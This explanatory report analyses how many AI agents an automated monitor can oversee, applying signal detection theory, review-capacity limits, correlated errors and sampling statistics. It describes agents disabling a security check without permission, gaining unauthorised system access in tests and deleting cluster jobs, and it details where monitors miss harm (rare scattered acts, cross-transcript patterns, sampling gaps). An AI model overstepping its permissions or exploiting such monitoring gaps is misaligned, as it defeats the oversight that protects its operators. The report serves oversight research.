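# How Many AI Agents Can an Automated Monitor Oversee?

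## What an automated monitor does and what limits its reach

An automated monitor is a language model that reads the record of another AI system's work and flags signs of harmful action. AI companies run these monitors over their own AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. An agent receives a task, issues a command, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or someone stops it. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that staff often use the model for tasks lasting an hour or a day. A fleet is all the agents that one monitoring system is responsible for. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own count of about 30,000 agents in its fleet at any one time in August 2026. No staff could read everything that so many agents write, so other models do most of the reading.

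### From a transcript to a human reader

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a set of software tests has become slow. For five hours the agent opens files, edits code and reruns the tests. In the fourth hour it finds that a security check is slowing the tests, and it switches the check off without permission. Software records the session in a transcript, which contains the engineer's instructions, the agent's text and reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other programs) and their results. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The command that switched off the check takes up a few dozen tokens in a transcript of perhaps a million.

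A second model, the monitor, reads all or part of the transcript, with instructions that describe what counts as harmful. Developers choose how much it reads. In April 2026, Anthropic ran two monitors side by side. One read only the agent's output, including its reasoning. The other also read the text the agent had received, but only for a sample of the traffic and whatever the first monitor had flagged.

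If the monitor flags the disabled security check, the flag joins a great many others, most of them false alarms. A second automated stage in Anthropic's pipeline discards the common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condenses what remains and puts the most worrying actions at the top. A researcher opens the transcript only after these steps, and judges whether the engineer's instructions in effect allowed the change and whether the agent has done the same in other sessions. If the case is serious, staff may reverse the damage, search for similar actions and change the safeguards.

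A transcript can drop out at any of these steps. Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but neither reached the researchers through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on more serious kinds of risk. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that later filters can discard what a monitor has correctly flagged.

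All of this reading happens after the agent has acted, so GovAI calls it offline monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the alternative, a blocking monitor, which the company built after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. When this monitor detects an attempt to break out of a testing environment, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

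Blocking prevents the harm, but the monitor has to assess each action without seeing the rest of the session, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. An offline monitor can take the whole session into account, but the response comes later. Pistillo and colleagues divide this delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to repair. The delay matters less for a disabled security check, which someone can switch back on the next morning, than for a stolen password, which nobody can recall. Anthropic itself considers offline monitoring unsuitable for actions whose effects are irreversible.

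### Span of control

Management theory has long had a name for the number of people whom one supervisor directly oversees: the span of control. Its best-known piece of arithmetic comes from V. A. Graicunas, a Lithuanian-American engineer and consultant, who in 1933 counted the relationships around a manager instead of the subordinates themselves. With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships. There are *n*(*n* − 1) cross-relationships, since Graicunas counted each pair of subordinates once from either side. And there are *n*(2^(*n*−1) − 1) group relationships: for every possible group of two or more subordinates, one for each member with whom the manager might chiefly be dealing. The sum is

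*n*(2^(*n*−1) + *n* − 1).

Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships. A sixth raises the total to 222, and ten subordinates give 5,210. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have no more than four or five.

The formula counts every relationship that could exist, including those that take up none of a manager's time, and firms have not kept to its limit. Average spans rose from about four towards ten in the 1980s, when cheap information technology took over much of the work of collecting and passing on information. The management writer Ralph Davis had already argued in 1951 that a supervisor of physical work on the shop floor could manage up to 30 people. Nobody has found a number that holds for all organisations. A lasting idea in this literature is that a supervisor who looks only at exceptions can oversee far more people than one who watches everybody, and automated monitoring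 takes that idea about as far as it will go.

For a monitoring system, span of control means the number of agents, and the volume of their transcripts, that it can cover at a stated level of detection. The detection level is essential because a monitor that never flags anything could "cover" any number of agents.

Unlike a manager, an automated monitor can be copied. A company can run 30,000 copies for 30,000 agents, and each copy can give its full attention to one transcript. The number of agents therefore sets no limit by itself. The limits come from computing budgets, human review, and patterns that no single transcript shows.

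The budget is the most flexible of these limits. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, list the expenses: storing a log of every model call and tool call, running automated checks over the log, and paying people to examine the flags. They report that one set of real-time checks at Anthropic added 23% to the cost of running a model, until the company cut the figure to about 1% by giving all traffic a cheap check and reserving the expensive analysis for the small share that looked risky. This arrangement is called a cascade. For a given design, the cost of monitoring is roughly proportional to the amount of text that agents produce, so a company that can afford to monitor a hundred agents can usually afford to spend the same percentage of its running costs on monitoring ten thousand. If it decides not to pay for full monitoring, it reads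 only a sample and misses harmful actions outside that sample.

Human review does not scale this way. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues assembled, monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. A company can hire more reviewers, but it has to find and train them, and people who watch for rare events have their own weaknesses.

The remaining limit is that a reader who sees one transcript at a time can miss harm that is visible only across several, even with unlimited money and staff. Anthropic gives an example in an Alignment Science Blog post about models that operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it is part of an ordinary test of the site or one of thousands of fraudulent clicks on advertisements. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states formally that harm can follow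 from several agents' transcripts together but from none of them alone. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, find that judges reading one transcript at a time miss failures visible only across transcripts.

Graicunas's arithmetic partly applies again here. Copying the monitor covers the *n* direct relationships but not the cross-relationships or group relationships. A company doesn't need to examine every possible group, because most agents in a fleet have nothing to do with one another, but it seldom knows beforehand which groups matter.

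### Length, volume and number

"More agents" can mean several things. Pistillo and colleagues describe a run in which OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. One person would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them all. If 130,000 agents had written a million tokens each, the total would have been the same and reading it once would have cost about as much, but the monitoring problem would have been different.

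The length of each transcript determines how much harmless text surrounds a harmful action. Length matters because models tend to become less accurate as they receive more text in one call, a decline researchers call context rot. Total volume determines the cost of reading. The number of agents determines how many transcripts can combine into a pattern and, at a given rate of false alarms per transcript, how many false flags arrive for review. Some of these quantities can rise while others stay the same. For instance, if a company gives the same agents longer tasks, length and volume increase but the number of agents does not.

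### Hits and false alarms

Three rates describe how a monitor performs on the transcripts it reads. The counts below are invented and describe a monitor that reads every transcript in a fleet.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. A reviewer who opens this monitor's flags at random will find harm in only about 7 of every 100, because the base rate is so low. Harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, so even a 1% false positive rate produces most of the flags.

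Nobody can fill in the top row of such a table for a working fleet, because that would require having already found every harmful transcript. Companies therefore estimate recall with synthetic attack transcripts, which researchers construct to contain a harmful action. GovAI points out that the estimate is informative only if these transcripts resemble real attacks.

### From harmful event to confirmed finding

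Recall describes one step of the pipeline. The share of harmful events that end as confirmed findings depends on all of them:

**share of harmful events confirmed = coverage × recall × share surviving later filters × share recognised by reviewers**

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. The equation is true by arithmetic as long as each factor is a share of what the previous step passed on. Written as counts of harmful events, the factors are read/all, flagged/read, surviving/flagged and recognised/surviving, and their product simplifies to recognised/all. The equation leaves out harm discovered in other ways, such as when a colleague notices bad code or a security system raises an alarm.

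The proviso is easy to break. A company that reads 90% of its agents' activity covers 90% of harmful events only if harm is as common in the unread 10% as in the rest. Multiplying rates from separate tests can also mislead. For example, half of all harmful transcripts might be blatant and half subtle, with the monitor and the reviewers each recognising every blatant case and no subtle one. Each would score 50% when tested separately, and multiplying the scores would give a joint detection rate of 25%. The true rate would be 50%, because the monitor would pass on only blatant cases and the reviewers would recognise all of them. If the reviewers instead recognised every subtle case and no blatant one, they would still score 50% when tested separately, but the true joint rate would be zero.

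Several proposals for outside scrutiny follow the same chain. GovAI wants companies to publish three figures. The first is the share of model outputs that they monitor, which is coverage. The second is the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach human review, which combines recall with survival through the filters. The third is the share of those transcripts that reviewers escalate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators inside the companies examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters and flag harm reliably, and whether staff handle the flags properly. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring all four factors together by planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and counting those that neither monitors nor people identify. That miss rate is one minus the product of the four factors.

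There is little published evidence on the later factors. When Anthropic inserted five test transcripts into a day's traffic, its second stage forwarded four of them. With so few transcripts, the result is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. A fleet produces 1,000 harmful transcripts in a year. Monitors read 90% of them, or 900, and flag 80% of those, or 720. Later filters keep 75% of the flagged transcripts, which leaves 540 for human review, and reviewers recognise 80% of these, or 432. Although every factor is at least 75%, the company confirms only 43% of the harmful transcripts. If the monitors flagged every harmful transcript they read and nothing else changed, the confirmed total would rise to 540. Of the other 460, the monitors would not have read 100, the filters would have removed 225,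 and reviewers would have seen 135 without recognising them as harmful.

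## Theory: why detection falls when the fleet grows and review capacity does not

A monitor's recall and false positive rate both depend on its threshold, which is how suspicious a transcript must look before the monitor flags it. The company running the monitor sets the threshold, but it is limited by how many flags people have time to read. If the fleet produces more transcripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the company has to raise the threshold so that a smaller share of transcripts are false alarms. More harmful transcripts then pass unflagged, and signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how many.

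### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, for example, monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of several ratings. Harmful transcripts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, since an authorised security test can look worse than a quiet theft of data. The company picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every transcript that reaches it.

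The simplest model assumes that harmless and harmful scores follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. Put the average harmless score at 0 and measure distance in standard deviations. The average harmful score then lies at *d′* ("d-prime"), the separation between the groups. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, a threshold *t* gives

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

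recall = Φ(*d′* − *t*).

With *d′* = 3, a threshold of 2 catches 84% of harmful transcripts and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers those rates to 50% and 0.13%.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, while a larger *d′* lifts the whole curve. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. In the normal model this area is Φ(*d′*/√2), or 0.98 for *d′* = 3. The benchmark's action-focused monitors reach areas of 0.95 and 0.99 on two kinds of misuse, equivalent to *d′* values of about 2.3 and 3.3. A *d′* of 3 therefore reasonably represents a good current monitor on test transcripts.

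### A fixed number of reviews

Let people review *C* flags a week, let the fleet produce *N* transcripts, and let π be the base rate. The expected number of flags must not exceed *C*:

*N* × [(1 − π) × false positive rate + π × recall] ≤ *C*.

When harm is rare, the second term in the brackets is tiny and nearly all flags are false. The false positive rate then has to stay near *C*/*N*. That fixes the threshold at Φ⁻¹(1 − *C*/*N*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and so

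recall ≈ Φ(*d′* − Φ⁻¹(1 − *C*/*N*)).

Take *C* = 50, Anthropic's approximate weekly figure according to Pistillo and colleagues.

| Transcripts a week | Permitted false positive rate | Threshold | Recall, *d′* = 2 | Recall, *d′* = 3 | Recall, *d′* = 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 46% | 82% |
| 500,000 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 4% | 24% | 61% |

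Within each recall column, only the monitor's threshold changes from row to row. The monitor reads every transcript and distinguishes harmful from harmless ones equally well in every row.

The number of harmful transcripts caught still rises as the fleet grows. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and *d′* = 3, the smallest fleet produces two or three harmful transcripts a year, and the monitor flags about two. The largest produces 260, of which the monitor flags about 61 and misses about 199. A company could therefore truthfully report that its monitoring catches more harmful transcripts every year, even while misses grow far faster.

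Recall depends on the ratio of *C* to *N*, not on either alone. If the largest fleet had 5,000 reviews a week, recall would return to 75%. If review capacity grew tenfold while the fleet grew a hundredfold, recall would be 46%. Small additions to the staff help little. At 500,000 transcripts, doubling the reviews from 50 to 100 raises recall only from 24% to 29%.

To keep recall at 75% while the fleet grows from 5,000 to 500,000 transcripts, the monitor's *d′* must rise from 3 to about 4.4. Each further tenfold growth requires a smaller increase than the last, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. Large fleets are therefore not necessarily beyond monitoring, but the monitor has to keep improving as the fleet grows for recall to stay the same.

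The derivation also shows why the area under the ROC curve is a poor guide for large fleets. The area averages recall over all false positive rates, and most of those rates would produce more flags than reviewers could check. A monitor with an area of 0.95 has a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 8% at 0.01%. The benchmark measures recall with up to 10% of harmless transcripts flagged. At 10%, the largest fleet would produce 50,000 false flags a week.

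An alternative is to fix the miss rate and let the workload vary. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that keep the fraction of AI errors escaping expert review below a chosen limit, with as few reviews as possible. The guarantee holds even if the stream of cases changes unpredictably, but experts must complete every review the algorithm selects. In the normal model with *d′* = 3, holding recall at 75% requires 50 reviews a week in the smallest fleet and 5,000 in the largest.

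### How many flags are real

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network with a couple of dozen users, one security officer and a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

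Bayes' rule converts a detector's error rates into the share of its alarms that are real:

share of flags that are real = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate].

Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. With perfect recall but a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed intrusions do. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high.

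For the AI monitor with *d′* = 3 and a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same rule gives one real case in about 1,300 flags at 5,000 transcripts a week, one in about 220 at 50,000, and one in about 43 at 500,000. A larger share of flags are real as the fleet grows because the higher threshold leaves only the most suspicious transcripts, but the monitor also catches a smaller share of the harmful ones. If the company required half of all flags to be real, perhaps because people stop taking alarms seriously when nearly all are false, it would have to raise the threshold to about 5.1, and the monitor would catch about 2% of harmful transcripts.

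Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records while intrusions probably don't increase at the same rate. He also noted a weakness in his calculations, which depend on the unit of analysis. A detector that judges single records has a different base rate from one that judges groups of ten, and a different number of chances to be wrong.

### Scoring every action

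For an AI agent the unit can be a whole transcript or each action in it. Suppose that a monitor scores every action, has a false positive rate *a* on each, and flags the transcript if any action reaches the threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless transcript of *k* actions is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

At *a* = 0.1%, a transcript of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm, and one of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance. Keeping that chance at 1% for 1,000 actions requires *a* to be about 0.001%. The monitor would then catch a single harmful action with a *d′* of 3 only about 10% of the time, compared with 75% for a monitor that scored the whole transcript once with the same separation.

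However, the separation may be much larger when the monitor scores a harmful command alone. In this example, scoring each action catches more if its *d′* exceeds about 4.9. Harm that takes several actions also gives the monitor several chances to detect it. Errors within one transcript are rarely independent, because a monitor that misinterprets the task at the fifth action will probably still misinterpret it at the sixth, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts.

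False alarms do accumulate in practice. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight monitors 237 worked physics solutions and asked them to find the first false step. In one condition, the monitors judged each step in turn, and a single positive verdict was enough to flag the solution. Anthropic's Fable 5 wrongly flagged about 3% of the error-free solutions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82%. The extra verdicts did not improve detection either. On average, the monitors missed 42% of flawed solutions when judging step by step and 38% when reading the whole solution. Part of that gap may exist because monitors judging step by step could not see the later steps.

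A monitor that judges fewer actions misses more bad behavior but raises fewer false alarms. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that audited every action had a recall of 81.5% and a false positive rate of 11.8%. When a tuned gate selected which actions it audited, recall fell to 72.8% and the false positive rate to 5.9%. The test had only 68 safe runs, so the number of false alarms fell from eight to four.

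### Testing the assumptions

The 24% figure depends on how the scores of harmless transcripts behave 3.7 standard deviations above their average, where almost nobody has data. One of the benchmark's main test sets contains 583 harmless transcripts, so a single false alarm there is a false positive rate of 0.17%. Measuring a rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000, takes tens of thousands of harmless transcripts.

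Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, worked out the limits of detecting rare signals for a much wider range of distributions than the normal. These limits depend on the likelihood ratio far out in the tail, meaning how much more common an extreme score is among signals than among noise. A monitor's limits can therefore be better or worse than the normal model implies. If a harmful action leaves a trace that no harmless transcript contains, the company can flag that trace in a fleet of any size without false alarms.

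The opposite case is probably more common. Suppose that one harmless transcript in 1,000 is a lookalike, such as an authorised security test, and that lookalikes get the same scores as harmful transcripts. A fleet of 500,000 then has 500 lookalikes, but reviewers can read only 50 transcripts. Recall therefore cannot exceed 10%, and with *d′* = 3 it is about 9% instead of 24%. Coarse scores have a similar effect. If the scale stops at 10 and 1% of harmless transcripts score 10, reviewers face 5,000 tied transcripts, and the company cannot raise the threshold any further.

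The derivation also treats errors on different transcripts as independent. Agents in a fleet often share instructions and tools, so one harmless habit can trigger false alarms on many transcripts at once. If false alarms came in batches of 50, averaging one batch a week, about 37% of weeks would have none and 26% would have 100 or more. Average recall would be unchanged, but reviewers would sit idle in some weeks and fall behind in others. A reviewer who recognises a batch can partly offset this by dismissing all of it together.

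A threshold that produces 50 false flags this month may produce more next month. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, found that one monitor with a threshold chosen for a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% in use. The same proportional increase would turn 50 expected false flags into 265. The false alarm rate is especially likely to drift when a fleet is growing, because growth usually brings new users and new kinds of harmless work.

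The proportion of harmful transcripts can also change. If a faulty update made 1% of a fleet's 50,000 transcripts harmful, the threshold from the table would produce about 232 real flags and 50 false ones. Reviewers could read only 50 of these, but about 41 would be real, and they would notice the problem within hours. The loss of recall matters most when harm is rare and scattered.

Even then, a company may be able to learn that harm exists without finding it. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) describes a statistic for testing whether a large collection of scores contains more high values than chance would produce. In one simulation, Donoho and Jin took a million scores and raised one in every 1,000 by two standard deviations. The statistic clearly separated such collections from pure noise, although a threshold that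 allowed 50 false flags would have caught only about 3% of the raised scores. The method requires knowing accurately how harmless scores are distributed, and drift like that seen in the robot study would look like harm.

### A second automated reader

A natural objection to this argument is that the reviewer need not be human. A second model can discard most of the false alarms before people see them, as in a cascade.

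If the first monitor in the fleet of 500,000 has *d′* = 3 and flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it raises 5,000 false flags and catches 75% of harmful transcripts. A second reader then checks the flagged transcripts, with the same error rates but errors unrelated to the first's. It passes on 1% of the false flags, or 50, and 75% of the correct flags. Together, the two catch 56% of harmful transcripts, while the first monitor alone would catch 24% with the same 50 reviews.

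Everything depends on the word "unrelated". If both readers have a false positive rate *a* and a recall *R*, and *r* is the correlation between their verdicts within each group of transcripts, then

joint false positive rate = *a*² + *r* × *a*(1 − *a*)

joint recall = *R*² + *r* × *R*(1 − *R*).

The last column of the table below gives the first monitor's recall if the company used it alone and raised its threshold until it produced as many false flags as the pair.

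| Correlation *r* | False flags left a week | Recall, both readers | Recall, first monitor alone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 545 | 58% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 1,040 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 2,030 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.56 | 2,822 | 67% | 68% |

A correlation of *r* = 0.1 leaves more than ten times as many false flags as independence would. At about *r* = 0.4, the second reader is no longer useful, because raising the first monitor's threshold works just as well. The 0.4 figure depends on the error rates and on the assumption that *r* is the same for harmless and harmful transcripts.

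Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, using data from repeated stool tests for bowel cancer. Of 1,299 people without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 would have tested positive twice. The second test cleared only about half of the false alarms, presumably because whatever caused the first result was often still there.

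Language models share errors as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation *r* carry as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The formula gives 2.2 for this panel, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

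Choosing strong models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when they picked the better of two responses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. None of these experiments measured false alarms on agent transcripts, so their correlations can't be used directly in the table, but they make it hard to assume a correlation near zero for two leading models.

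In tests by Hossain and colleagues, pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 89% for the leading ones. A weak model used as a second reader would add independent judgement but would also dismiss many of the real cases that reached it.

A company can measure whether a particular second reader helps by running it on transcripts the first monitor flagged, having people check which flags were false, and comparing the pair with the first monitor alone at a higher threshold. Harmless transcripts that the first monitor passed are plentiful, but *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) warns that they may not resemble the ones it wrongly flags. A second reader could clear nearly all of the passed transcripts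 and still agree with the first monitor's false flags.

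## Theory: what checking a random sample can and cannot catch

The calculations above mostly assumed that the monitor reads every transcript. If a company cannot afford that, the monitor reads a sample, as one of Anthropic's two monitors did in April 2026. A random sample of fixed size can show how often agents misbehave, almost regardless of the fleet's size. But to keep the same chance of catching one particular harmful action, the monitor has to read a number of transcripts that grows in proportion to the fleet.

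### Estimating a rate or catching an event

*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) illustrates the first aim with sand. If a given fraction of the grains in well-mixed sand is black, a handful will probably contain a black one, whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

Inspectors of imported plants rely on the same fact. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) lists how many units of a shipment an inspector must examine to have a 95% chance of finding at least one infested unit. The table below applies this arithmetic to transcripts, assuming the monitor recognises every harmful transcript it reads. The last figure comes from Rivest's approximation.

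| Transcripts in the fleet | Sample needed if 1% are harmful | Sample needed if 10 are harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | about 25,900 |

If harm stays at 1% of transcripts, the sample needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful transcript barely grows with the fleet. But if the number of harmful transcripts stays at ten, the sample has to remain about 26% of all transcripts. Rivest's approximation for the sample size is *N*(1 − e^(−3/*b*)), where *N* is the number of objects and *b* is the number of bad ones, so the share to test depends only on *b*. With *b* = 1, a company has to read 95% of its transcripts to have a 95% chance of reading the harmful one.

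Rivest wrote about election audits. Some American states required officials to check a flat percentage of the results, such as 1%. By his rule of thumb, a 1% sample is large enough only if at least 300 of the objects are bad.

The sample size needed to estimate a rate of harm hardly depends on the size of the fleet, but it depends a great deal on how rare harm is. If one transcript in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it reads, it must read about 333,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of them. A fleet that produces 500,000 transcripts a week generates that many in five days, while a fleet that produces 5,000 a week needs more than a year.

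One case also gives a poor estimate of how often harm occurs. If the monitor finds *m* harmful transcripts in a sample, the standard error is roughly 1/√*m* of the estimated rate, or 50% for four cases and 10% for a hundred. The company must also divide the observed rate by the monitor's recall, because the monitor missed some of the harmful transcripts it read.

### The chance of catching at least one

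Let *q* be the sampling rate and *r* the monitor's recall (not, as in the last section, a correlation). The monitor reads a given harmful action with probability *q* and flags what it reads with probability *r*, so it catches the action with probability *qr* and misses it with probability 1 − *qr*. If agents carry out *k* harmful actions and the monitor's chances of catching them are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *qr*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

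1 − (1 − *qr*)^*k*.

The formula assumes that people check every flag and recognise the real ones. Solving it for a 95% chance gives *k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *qr*), or roughly 3/(*qr*) when *qr* is small. The table uses a recall of 0.9.

| Sampling rate *q* | Chance of catching a single action | Chance of catching at least one of 10 | Actions needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 22.5% | 92% | 12 |
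| 5% | 4.5% | 37% | 66 |
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 1,663 |

Even the lowest sampling rate is enough to catch a fault that affects much of a fleet. Suppose a bad software update puts the same harmful action into 1% of 500,000 weekly transcripts. A monitor that reads 0.2% of the transcripts has a 72% chance of catching a case on the first day and is almost certain to catch one within the week. By the end of the week, agents will have repeated the action thousands of times, which may be tolerable if staff can undo it.

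The monitor has only one chance to catch a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so it catches the act with probability *qr*. Even if the monitor reads everything, that probability is 90%, so no sampling rate can give a company a 95% chance of catching such an act.

In other fields, inspectors choose *k* by asking how many violations it takes to do serious damage. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to find at least one defective item if there are enough to account for a significant quantity of missing nuclear material. In one of Rivest's examples, a candidate wins by 1% in a county of 400 precincts, and a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. Reversing that result takes ten corrupt precincts, and officials who recount 103 precincts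 have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Sampling works there because no single precinct can change the outcome, whereas some agents can do serious damage with one command.

Sampling also reduces the monitor's reading more than it reduces human review. In the last section's example of a fleet with 500,000 transcripts a week, *d′* = 3 and 50 human reviews, a monitor that reads everything at a threshold high enough to limit false flags to about 50 catches 24% of harmful transcripts. A monitor that reads a random 1%, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless transcripts, also produces about 50 false flags. It catches 75% of the harmful transcripts it reads, but only 0.75% of all harmful transcripts. A company that is short of reviewers but not of computing power should therefore have its monitor read everything.

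### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the monitor reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts and finds no harm. At a base rate of π, the chance of this result is (1 − π*r*)^*n*. The highest base rate that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that limit is

π ≈ 3/(*nr*).

Medical researchers use the version with *r* = 1, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. The article warns against treating an operation as safe just because nothing has gone wrong so far.

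With 10,000 clean transcripts and a recall of 0.9, the upper limit on the share of harmful transcripts is 0.033%. A fleet producing 500,000 transcripts a week could therefore produce up to about 167 harmful ones in that time. If recall is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.06%, or 300 a week, and at 0.1 it is 0.3%, or 1,500 a week. Recall also differs between kinds of harm. If the monitor never recognises a certain kind, a clean sample of any size puts no limit on how common it is.

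Auditors call this method discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains that the auditor expects the inventory to be in order and that even one defective item in the sample often triggers further action. If the inspections are free of error, a clean sample of about 240 items would let the auditor state with 95% confidence that an inventory of 1,000 items contains no more than 10 defective ones.

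Financial auditors separate errors due to *q* from errors due to *r*. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US public companies, and its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, calls the danger that a sample differs from the whole "sampling risk". "Nonsampling risk" includes an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document they have read. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticize the rule of three and argue that a statistician should use Bayes' rule to combine the clean sample with whatever else is known. They warn that a deliberately cautious bound can distort later calculations. For example, after 1,000 clean transcripts with perfect recall, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%. An analyst who began by treating all base rates as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.1%, so a company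 that planned for 0.3% would be preparing for three times the expected harm.

Winkler and his co-authors also point out that different priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. In the same example, another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, lowers the upper limit to about 0.19%. The Livermore report likewise uses background information about an inventory to justify smaller samples. For AI agents, much of the background information comes from earlier models, and a company has to judge how far it applies to a new one.

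### Choosing which transcripts to read

A company usually knows something about where harm is likely. In stratified sampling, it divides transcripts into groups and draws a random sample from each, possibly at different rates. The International Plant Protection Convention advises that stratified sampling will almost always improve detection where it is feasible. Risk-weighted sampling uses higher rates for groups in which harm seems more likely or would be more severe.

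Suppose that 10,000 of a fleet's 100,000 transcripts come from agents with access to live systems, and that this risky group contains 80% of the harmful transcripts. The company can afford to read 5,000 transcripts, and recall is 0.9. Uniform sampling catches 4.5% of harmful transcripts. Reading 4,500 from the risky group and 500 from the rest catches about 32%. Spending the whole budget on the risky group would raise this to 36%, but would provide no information about the other 90,000 transcripts. If the monitor flags none of the 500 transcripts sampled from those 90,000, their base rate is probably below 0.67%, which still allows for up to 600 harmful ones.

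If the company is wrong and harm is equally common in both groups, the weighted sample still catches 4.5% of the harm on average, the same as a uniform sample. It catches less than a uniform sample only if the "risky" group is safer than the rest. If that group contained just 2% of the harm, the weighted sample would catch 1.3%.

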